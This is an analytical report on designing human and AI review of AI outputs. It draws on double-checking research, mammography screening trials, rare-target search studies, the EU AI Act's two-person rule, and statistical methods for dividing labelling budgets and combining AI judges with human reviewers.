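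*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of ways to improve the practice, describes how to make a check independent. The second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order, and looks at the first nurse's check only after finishing. For an AI output, the second person would get the task, the source documents and the output, but not the first person's verdict or comments.

An organisation could reasonably hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second after a pass, but show the reasons after a fail. A pass gives the second reviewer nothing specific to verify and may make them less careful. If a fail names a specific error, such as a wrong dosage, the second reviewer can confirm it, and hiding it would waste the first reviewer's work. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

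### Less effort in pairs

People may also try less hard because they know somebody else is checking, even if they never see that person's verdict. Psychologists call this social loafing. Helene Cymek of the Technical University of Berlin tested it in two experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants handled several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system for failures. Some worked alone and others with a partner.

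Participants who shared the task and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance cross-checked less and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. Two partners together did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and two partners together found more failures than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, which describes an earlier experiment with the same three kinds of group, reports a similar drop in cross-checking among people who had a partner and expected no feedback.

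A 25% drop for each partner is not enough by itself to cancel the benefit of a second person. If the partners' misses were independent, two partners would still catch more failures than one person working alone, unless that person caught at least eight ninths of them. So either the solo participants caught nearly all the failures, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest gain.

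In the running example, a 25% drop would lower each rater's catch rate from 70% to 52.5%. Two blind checkers who must both pass an output would then accept 22.6% of defects instead of 9%. If they rejected sound outputs as often as before, the cost would rise from 1.71 to 2.38, which is more than a single check by someone who feels fully responsible. (If less searching also produced a quarter fewer false rejects, it would be 2.18, about the same as a single check.)

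The partner can also be a machine. In a 2023 experiment described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. On five occasions used for comparison, students who worked with a robot found 3.3 defects on average and those who worked alone found 4.2, according to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). The first group therefore missed 34% of the defects and the second missed 16%. People who review an output after an AI checker has approved it are in a similar situation to the students who worked with a robot.

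These experiments used volunteers, short sessions and mistakes that harmed nobody. Professional reviewers might loaf less because they have reputations to protect, or more because they do the same work for years under time pressure. An organisation can easily try the laboratory remedy by recording each person's verdict under their own name and regularly telling them how many known defects they caught.

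### Mammograms and arbitration

In most of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In this report's terms, recalling a woman for further tests is a fail, missing a cancer is a false accept, and recalling a healthy woman is a false reject. British screening centres send disagreements to arbitration, and some send every recall, even when both radiologists agree.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured how arbitration affects both kinds of error. They used the original readers' decisions on 45,602 women in London and had pairs of readers arbitrate again. The women's records covered more than three years, so the researchers also knew about cancers that appeared later.

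| Two human readers | Recall if either reader says so | After arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (false accepts) | 44.3% | 52.0% |
| Healthy women recalled (false rejects) | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The share of missed cancers looks alarming because it includes cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later, many of which no human reader had noticed on the original image. Arbitration spared about 2,300 healthy women a recall, but it also decided against recalling about 56 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. It avoided roughly 42 false alarms for each cancer missed.

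The study also shows that arbitrators can overrule a correct flag when they can't see what the checker has flagged. The researchers replaced the second human reader with an AI system from Google. At least one of the two, the system or the first reader, then flagged about a third of the cancers that surfaced later, compared with about 14% for two humans. After arbitration, only about 8% were still flagged. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI system. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. Of those 84, the system had marked only the correct place in 24 and missed it entirely in 36. Some overruled recalls were therefore correct by chance, but others were real findings that the arbitrators couldn't confirm.

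When two raters disagree about a difficult AI output and the adjudicator shares their training and habits, the rater who found a subtle defect may lose the argument. It helps to require the dissenting rater to say exactly where the defect is, and to give the adjudicator a way to test it.

Replacing the second reader halved the number of first readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time still fell by 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

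### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly divided 105,934 Swedish women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total.

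| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cases sent to a consensus meeting | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers without recalling significantly more healthy women. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't automatically good. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, after a clear result.

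*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading is not worse by more than the agreed margin of 20%, but it doesn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Screening missed 19.5% of cancers with AI and 26.2% without, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women received a false alarm.

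The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using one reader instead of two. The radiologists saw the AI system's risk scores, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas, which they were told to look at only at the end of their own reading. They still made the final decisions. They were instructed to recall the images the system rated as extra-high risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. One radiologist with the system did at least as well as two without it, but the result doesn't show how one radiologist without it would have done on the low-risk images.

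Other studies have found smaller gains. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as double reading, with a ratio of 1.01. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviewed MASAI and two other prospective trials. One replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers. The other, in a Korean programme with one reader per image, found 13.8% more with AI support. The reviewers advised against using their average of the three trials because the trials addressed different questions. A much larger trial, launched in England in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

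The idea of giving risky outputs a second check applies to AI work more easily than the numbers do. Radiologists learn from biopsies and later diagnoses whether they were right, so developers can train and test a risk score on millions of known outcomes. An organisation that reviews AI-written contracts may not learn about a bad clause for years, if ever. A risk score from one AI system may also be low for exactly the defects that another AI system makes look convincing.

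### When defects are rare

Fewer than one mammogram in a hundred shows a cancer. Reviewers of a good AI system's output also have few errors to find, and experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rarer.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones when they could correct a hasty answer. This suggested that much of the difference came from pressing "no" too quickly out of habit. But in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz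 and Wolfe (2009) found that the difference remained in a harder task with pictures of luggage, even when people could correct their answers.

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this by adding mammograms with known cancers to the normal work of a clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. The session differed from clinical work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

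Work on AI outputs has so far produced more argument than measurement. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive large numbers of AI-assisted submissions, Naito (2026) argues that better models will reduce the work of judging each output largely because reviewers check less when errors are rare. In the laboratory tasks, people spent seconds searching for a known object. Someone reading a legal brief doesn't know what the defect will look like, which could make the effect stronger or weaker.

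The rarity of defects also affects the choice of design. Among outputs that get a second check, 3.6% are defective if the check follows a pass and 44% if it follows a fail, compared with 10% of all outputs. If seeing so few defects after a pass raised the second checker's false accept rate from 30% to 40%, the two-pass plan would accept 12% of defects instead of 9%, and its cost would rise from 1.67 to 1.82.

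Planting defects might restore checkers' attention by making defects less rare. If 1% of outputs are defective, adding 10 planted defects to every 100 outputs raises the share to 10% and increases the work by a tenth. Raising the share to half would take 98 planted defects and nearly double the work. Airport security uses a version of this method. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterward identifies them to the screener as fake.

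The best evidence that practice can help people detect rare targets comes from *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), by Wolfe and colleagues. Several attempts to make people more alert failed, but after a series of short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback, people kept up their detection rate during ordinary periods with few targets and no feedback. This suggests giving reviewers of AI outputs a short set with many known defects at regular intervals between ordinary work, and showing them the answers immediately.

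The same study found that rarity mostly changed how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target, and did not make them worse at telling targets from other objects. Practice that reverses this shift will therefore produce fewer false accepts but more false rejects. Suppose it lowers the false accept rate from 50% to 30% and raises the false reject rate from 5% to 10%. At a 10% defect rate, this reduces the loss from accepted defects by 1.00 per output and increases the loss from rejected good work by 0.23. At a 1% defect rate, the reduction is only 0.10 and the increase is 0.25, so the organisation would be better off without the practice. MASAI also made use of people's tendency to want more evidence when targets are rare. It showed radiologists the risk scores partly so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

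### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two human checks for one kind of AI output, remote biometric identification. These systems identify a person from a distance, for example by comparing a face in a camera image with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport.

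The main exception to the two-person requirement is wide, because it covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities have strong reasons to use the technology. In these areas, the requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The duty was originally to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this type to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

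Of the plans in the table, the article prescribes the one in which both checkers must pass the output. This protects people against false identifications but does nothing about people the system fails to recognise. With the example's error rates, two independent checkers would confirm 9% of false matches, and 19.5% if the second copied the first one's verdict half the time. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent, but the article doesn't state whether the second person may know the first person's verdict. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests recording the verifications automatically in the system's logs. A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but it shows that they judged independently only if the software also hid the first verdict from the second person.

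## Dividing a budget among many outputs

The best way to divide a fixed budget, say 1,000 checks a month, among outputs depends on the goal. An organisation that must accept or reject every output needs the right decision on each one. If it wants to know a system's defect rate, or which of two systems is better, mistakes on single outputs matter only when they distort the overall estimate or comparison. If it generates thousands of attempted proofs, it may want to find the few valid ones without using up its experts' time.

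### Comparing two systems

Suppose two AI checkers classify outputs as sound or defective. One is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, but the organisation doesn't know which is which. It can buy 300 human labels, each right 75% of the time, and will choose the checker that agrees with the labels more often. It could label 300 outputs once each, or label fewer outputs several times each and use the majority label.

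| Labels per output | Outputs labelled | Accuracy of the majority label | Chance of choosing the better checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 100 | 84% | 85% |
| 5 | 60 | 90% | 82% |

(The figures assume that all errors are independent, and they count a tie as a failure.)

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that one label per output is the best choice in this kind of comparison if the budget is large enough. Only outputs on which the two checkers disagree help show which is better. They disagree on 38% of outputs, so 300 outputs contain about 114 useful cases and 100 outputs contain only 38. If a label is right with probability q and the checkers' accuracies differ by ε, the better checker's average lead per output is (2q − 1)ε. Using the majority of three labels multiplies this lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. Spreading the same labels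 over three times as many outputs helps more, because it reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

That comparison relies on loose bounds, so it makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a wrong choice shrinks as the sample grows. If the better checker gains a point on an output with probability x, loses one with probability y and draws with probability z, that rate is −ln(2√(xy) + z) per output. In the example, it is 0.33% per label with single labels and 0.21% with three labels per output. An organisation that wanted a very small chance of error would need about 58% more labels if it labelled every output three times instead of once. Dorner and Hardt show that the rate per label is higher with single labels than with any odd number of repeated labels. They also tested nearly five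 billion combinations of values numerically and conjecture that the result holds for budgets of every size.

The tighter bound also helps with larger comparisons. If labels and rival models are each right 75% of the time and the best model is right 85% of the time, the tighter bound guarantees a 95% chance of picking the best among more than 17 models with 1,500 single labels. The bound researchers usually use can't guarantee this even for two models.

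The theorem assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong on every output. Hard cases that mislead most raters break this assumption, and Dorner and Hardt warn that the true ranking of systems can then be reversed. The theorem also assumes that labels are at least as accurate when only the better checker is right as when only the worse one is. This fails if, for example, the worse checker has learned the raters' mistakes. Finally, it assumes that differences in difficulty don't make majority labels less accurate mainly on outputs where only the worse checker is right. If they did, repeated labels would favour the better checker.

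A similar bias can arise when people check the outputs of two AI systems. Suppose 10% of system A's outputs are defective, and raters pass 30% of those. 12% of system B's outputs are defective, but the defects are harder to spot, so raters pass 60% of them. If raters also fail 10% of the sound outputs from each system, they pass 84.0% of A's outputs and 86.4% of B's, and the worse system looks better. Using the majority verdict of three raters widens the gap, with 89.6% of A's outputs passing and 93.3% of B's.

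Dorner and Hardt make two other exceptions, for cases where the cost of obtaining outputs is not negligible and cases where the exact error rate matters more than the ranking. In the running example, an organisation that knows its raters' error rates and corrects for them can measure the defect rate with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points from 1,000 single checks, or 2.2 points from three checks on each of 333 outputs. But if each output costs more than about 0.11 to produce, roughly half the price of a check, three checks per output give a smaller standard error for the same budget. Without a correction, single checks give an estimated defect rate of 16% and majorities of three give 10.4%, when the true rate is 10%.

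### When the spread of opinion matters

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They summarise *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study of tasks on which people legitimately disagree, such as judging whether a comment is toxic.

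The study simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of disagreement from five sets of real ratings. Each simulated item had its own distribution of opinions. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's from one mixed with 10% to 40% random noise. The study varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and measured how reliably a statistical test found A better. For every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest budget that was enough almost always used more than ten ratings per item.

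The best division depended on the score. When it counted only whether a model matched the majority answer, more items helped more than more raters, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. When it compared the whole range of human answers with the whole range of model answers, more raters per item helped. (The simulation also gave each model as many answers per item as there were raters. Some of the benefit of a higher number may therefore come from sampling the models more often, which is much cheaper than hiring people.)

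Suppose every letter that one AI system writes annoys 30% of readers, while 30% of another system's letters annoy everyone and the rest annoy nobody. With one reader per letter, both systems get complaints about 30% of their letters, no matter how many letters people read. With two readers per letter, the first system's readers disagree on 42% of letters and the second's on none. Two readers per letter are enough to show that the systems differ, but not to measure how divisive a particular letter is. Measuring a 30% share of annoyed readers to within 15 percentage points takes about 36 readers for that letter.

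An organisation that wants to rank systems by how often they are right should usually label more items rather than collect more labels per item. If it wants to know how opinion divides, it needs several raters on each item. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find out whether the instructions are ambiguous, before collecting single labels at scale.

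### Deciding on every output

When each output needs a decision, the next check should go where it lowers the expected loss most. The saving is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after the next verdict. For an unchecked output in the running example, the saving is 4.50 − 1.95 = 2.55, before subtracting the price of the check. The last column of the table shows the saving from several checks in a row, stopping when appropriate, divided by the average number of checks used.

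| Verdicts so far | Chance of a defect | Loss if decided now | Saving from one more check | Best saving per check from a series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4.50 | 2.55 | 2.6 |
| One pass, one fail | 21% | 3.97 | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| One pass | 3.6% | 1.79 | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| One fail | 44% | 2.81 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Two passes | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0 | 0.3 |

One more check on a failed output saves nothing because it can't change the decision to reject it. Even after a pass, the chance of a defect would be 21%, well above the 9.1% at which rejecting starts to cost less than accepting. Two passes in a row would change the decision, so the organisation should either plan for several checks on that output or buy none.

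A rule that always chooses the check with the largest immediate benefit would miss checks that help only in combination. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, state that such a rule gives the lowest total loss for any budget if each further rating on an item is worth no more than the last. Their data on emotions in conversations fit that condition on average. In two of three collections, a first extra label reduced the error in predicting another person's label by about 0.58 on their scale, and a second reduced it by about 0.2. In those two collections, giving more labels to the items expected to benefit most worked better than giving every item the same number. It did not in the third, where the gains were small and hard to predict. Accept-or-reject decisions often violate the condition, because a second verdict can be worth more than the first if the first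 alone cannot change the decision.

An organisation can avoid the problem by turning its budget into a price. It solves the recursion for the best stopping rule as before, but raises the assumed price of a check until the plan uses as many checks as it can afford. With 1,000 outputs and a budget of about 2,000 checks, a price of 0.85 gives this plan:

- check every output once and reject those that fail;
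- check the others again and accept those that pass;
- give outputs with a pass and then a fail up to two more checks, and accept them only if they pass both.

This takes about 2,020 checks and leaves an expected loss of 1,071. Checking every output twice and requiring it to pass both times takes 2,000 checks and leaves an expected loss of 1,305.

The gain is larger when outputs differ in risk before anyone checks them. Suppose 500 outputs come from a stream with 2% defects and 500 from a stream with 18%, and the budget covers only 500 checks. Without checks, the organisation would accept the first stream and reject the second. Checking a random half of all the outputs saves 300, and checking each output in the riskier stream once saves 495. The best option, which saves about 700, is to check only about 279 of the riskier outputs, recheck those that pass, and reject the rest of that stream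 unchecked. The MASAI trial similarly reserved the second radiologist for mammograms with the highest risk scores, though every image still got at least one reading.

Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to where checks should go. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditing an AI judge that compares two answers. The method sends people mainly the comparisons on which their agreement with the judge is least certain. This makes sense if wrongly choosing one answer is as bad as wrongly choosing the other. But in the running example, the least certain outputs after one check are the 160 that failed, each with a 44% chance of a defect. A second check on each of them would save nothing, while the same 160 checks on outputs that had passed would save about 123.

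### How many human reviews an AI judge replaces

An AI judge can rate every output at little cost, and people can then review a random sample to correct for its errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for the size of that sample when the aim is to estimate an average, such as the share of good answers. The estimate adjusts the AI's ratings using the differences between human and AI ratings in the sample. It remains valid even if the AI is a poor judge, because the sample is random.

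Let n* be the number of human ratings that the study would need without AI, N the number of outputs that the AI rates, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain. Solving Kim's equation for the number of human reviews n gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If R² is 0.7, a study that would need 200 human ratings without AI ratings needs 65 with 2,000 AI ratings and 93 with 400. Adding more AI ratings helps less and less, because the number of human ratings needed can't fall below the original number times (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is 0.1, even unlimited AI ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed by only a tenth.

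R² can be low for a judge that seems accurate. Suppose an AI judge flags 80% of defective outputs and clears 80% of sound ones. If half of the outputs are defective, R² is 0.36. At the running example's 10% defect rate, it is only 0.17, so the judge replaces at most 17 of every 100 human reviews in a random sample. (A panel of AI judges may add little, since their mistakes tend to coincide.)

When the AI predicts human ratings well for some kinds of output and badly for others, Kim recommends giving more reviews to the kinds it predicts badly. In one example, the AI rates 500 outputs of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and the study needs the precision of 200 human ratings. The best allocation takes 94 reviews, 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, while a poor choice of sampling rates takes 195. Compared with reviewing every kind at the same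 rate, though, the best allocation saved at most 12.9% in Kim's calculations.

The AI's verdicts can also define the groups. Choi and colleagues describe the standard rule, Neyman allocation, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the quality being measured. The judge above flags 26% of outputs and clears the other 74%. Of the flagged outputs, 31% are defective, compared with 2.7% of the cleared ones. The rule therefore assigns half of the reviews to each group, so flagged outputs get nearly twice their share. If the AI has judged many outputs, this takes 36% fewer human reviews than a random sample without AI for the same precision. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would save about half as much.

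Choi and colleagues tested a simpler version that groups a model's answers by the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because people review a random sample within each group. With 200 reviews of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, the typical error in its estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when reviews were proportional to group size. A simple random sample would have given about 2.8 points. When every group got the same number of reviews, the error was 4.6 points, because too many reviews went to small groups.

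### Mixing AI and human verdicts as they arrive

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, use each verdict to help decide what to buy next. Their method, SCALE, is for choosing between two possible values of a share, such as whether 10% or 20% of outputs are defective, not for accepting or rejecting a particular output.

SCALE extends Wald's test, in which a running score rises or falls with each verdict until it reaches a boundary. The organisation starts with a fixed pool of outputs. For each one, it either asks a person directly or asks the AI first and uses the AI's answer to decide whether to ask a person too. If the pool runs out before the score reaches a boundary, the organisation decides using a fixed test chosen in advance. It reserves part of the permitted error for this test so that the whole procedure stays within its error limits.

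The score changes below are for an AI judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of output. Positive numbers favour a defect rate of 20%, and negative ones favour 10%.

| Verdict | Output is defective or flagged | Output is sound or cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Person, without AI | +0.69 | −0.12 |
| AI alone | +0.21 | −0.08 |
| Person, after the AI has flagged the output | +0.49 | −0.33 |
| Person, after the AI has cleared the output | +0.78 | −0.03 |

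A human verdict usually changes the score by only 0.03 if the AI has already cleared the output, because people will nearly always find it sound, but either verdict changes the score substantially if the AI has flagged the output. On average, a human verdict on a flagged output provides five to seven times as much information as one on a cleared output. The AI therefore saves money mostly by showing which outputs people should check.

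In the simulations, obtaining an output and asking the AI each cost 1. When a human verdict cost 10 and both error limits were 1%, SCALE cost 1,093 on average, compared with 1,718 for people alone and 2,021 for the AI alone, a saving of 36% over the cheaper option. With error limits of 0.01%, the saving was 39%. SCALE saved almost nothing when a human verdict cost 2, because people were then cheap enough to judge everything, or 50, because SCALE then used almost only the AI.

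Ham and colleagues also prove that no valid method can cost substantially less when the error limits are very small. The simulated savings are less certain to carry over to real reviews, because they come from one AI judge with exactly known error rates, independent outputs and settings tuned separately for each case. For an unfamiliar judge, the paper adds a pilot in which people and the AI judge rate the same outputs, and it widens the boundaries to allow for errors in the pilot's estimates.

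### Finding the few valid results

When most candidates are bad, an AI filter can save experts from reading them, but it must not discard the rare good ones. Nie and colleagues judge such filters with the workload formula from the first section, which gives the number of candidates experts must review for each valid one that passes the filter.

Suppose 5% of candidates are valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of those. Experts need 13.3 reviews for each valid result if the filter removes 38.4% of invalid candidates, and 6.9 if it removes 70.4%. Nie and colleagues measured these two removal rates on solutions to competition math problems. Repeated votes by an AI model gave the lower rate, and their own method, OSVerify, gave the higher rate with the same model.

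OSVerify separates looking for errors from confirming them. One part of the program repeatedly splits a solution into pieces and looks for possible errors in each, with the whole solution as context. Another part examines each suggested error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. OSVerify rejects the solution if it confirms even one serious error. Collecting more votes on whole solutions eventually stopped helping, but judging one suspected error was easier for the same model than judging a whole proof.

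Training the part that confirms errors raised the removal rate to 89.6%, which would reduce the workload to 3.1 reviews. The gains were smaller on research-level problems. Voting removed 35.9% of invalid solutions there, which would mean 13.8 reviews if 5% of candidates were valid. On the same assumption, OSVerify removed 58.0% (9.4 reviews) and the trained version 62.3% (8.5 reviews). The researchers set the cut-off for rejection using the known answers, so an organisation that has to estimate it from a small sample may lose more valid results than planned. The untrained version's 70.4% removal rate had a standard deviation of 14 points across repeated samples.

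### What happens when the reviewer is wrong

Kim's formula, SCALE and the workload formula for OSVerify all treat the human verdict as correct. In Kim's case this is partly by definition, because the goal is to estimate what the human raters would say about all the outputs. The assumption becomes a problem when an organisation wants to know how many outputs are actually defective.

Suppose an organisation uses only human verdicts to test whether the defect rate is 10% or 20%, with a 1% limit on both errors. SCALE's scores for direct human verdicts add 0.69 for each fail and subtract 0.12 for each pass, so the total rises on average when people fail more than 14.5% of outputs. The raters in the running example fail 16% when the true defect rate is 10%, which moves the total towards the wrong answer. A Wald test with these scores would then conclude that the rate is 20% about 79% of the time.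 Lowering the error limits to 0.01% would increase this to about 93%, because the test would run longer and the bias would build up further.

The test works again if it accounts for the raters' known error rates. The raters fail 16% of outputs when the true defect rate is 10%, and 22% when it is 20%, so the organisation can test 16% against 22% instead of 10% against 20%. Each human verdict then provides less than a third as much information as an error-free one, so the test needs about 3.3 to 3.6 times as many verdicts.

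Raters' mistakes also distort estimates of the AI judge's accuracy. The judge described above flags 80% of defective outputs, but it appears to flag only 46% if an organisation treats every output that a rater failed as defective, because more than half of those outputs are sound. SCALE's pilot would have this problem too, since it uses human verdicts to estimate the AI's error rates. If the judge made the same mistakes as the raters, it would instead look better than it is.

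Choi and colleagues extend their correction for AI judges to human reviewers, but they derive the method without testing it. With this correction, the organisation in the running example needs about four times as many checks as it would with a perfect reviewer to reach the same precision. Correcting the AI judge's measured error rates as well works only if the judge and the human reviewers make errors independently.

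The correction relies on estimated error rates, and further checks can't remove the uncertainty in those estimates. If an organisation measures the rates on 323 defective and 139 sound outputs, the sizes calculated earlier for a margin of five points, its estimate of the defect rate will have a standard error of at least 3.8 points, even after a million checks. Most of that error comes from uncertainty in the false reject rate, so increasing the number of known sound outputs to 2,000 lowers the minimum to 1.1 points. If nobody has measured the error rates, people can't estimate the defect rate from a single verdict per output, however many outputs they check.

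The effect is severe when valid results are rare. In the example with 6.9 reviews per valid result, the reviewer sees 5.9 invalid candidates for each valid one. With the running example's error rates, the reviewer accepts an average of 0.9 valid and 1.8 invalid candidates from this group, so only about a third of accepted results are valid. If three independent reviewers must all accept a result, and a candidate is dropped at its first rejection, 82% of accepted results are valid. This takes about 15 reviews per valid result accepted, more than twice the original 6.9. It may take more, because the invalid candidates that get past an AI filter may also be the hardest for people to reject.
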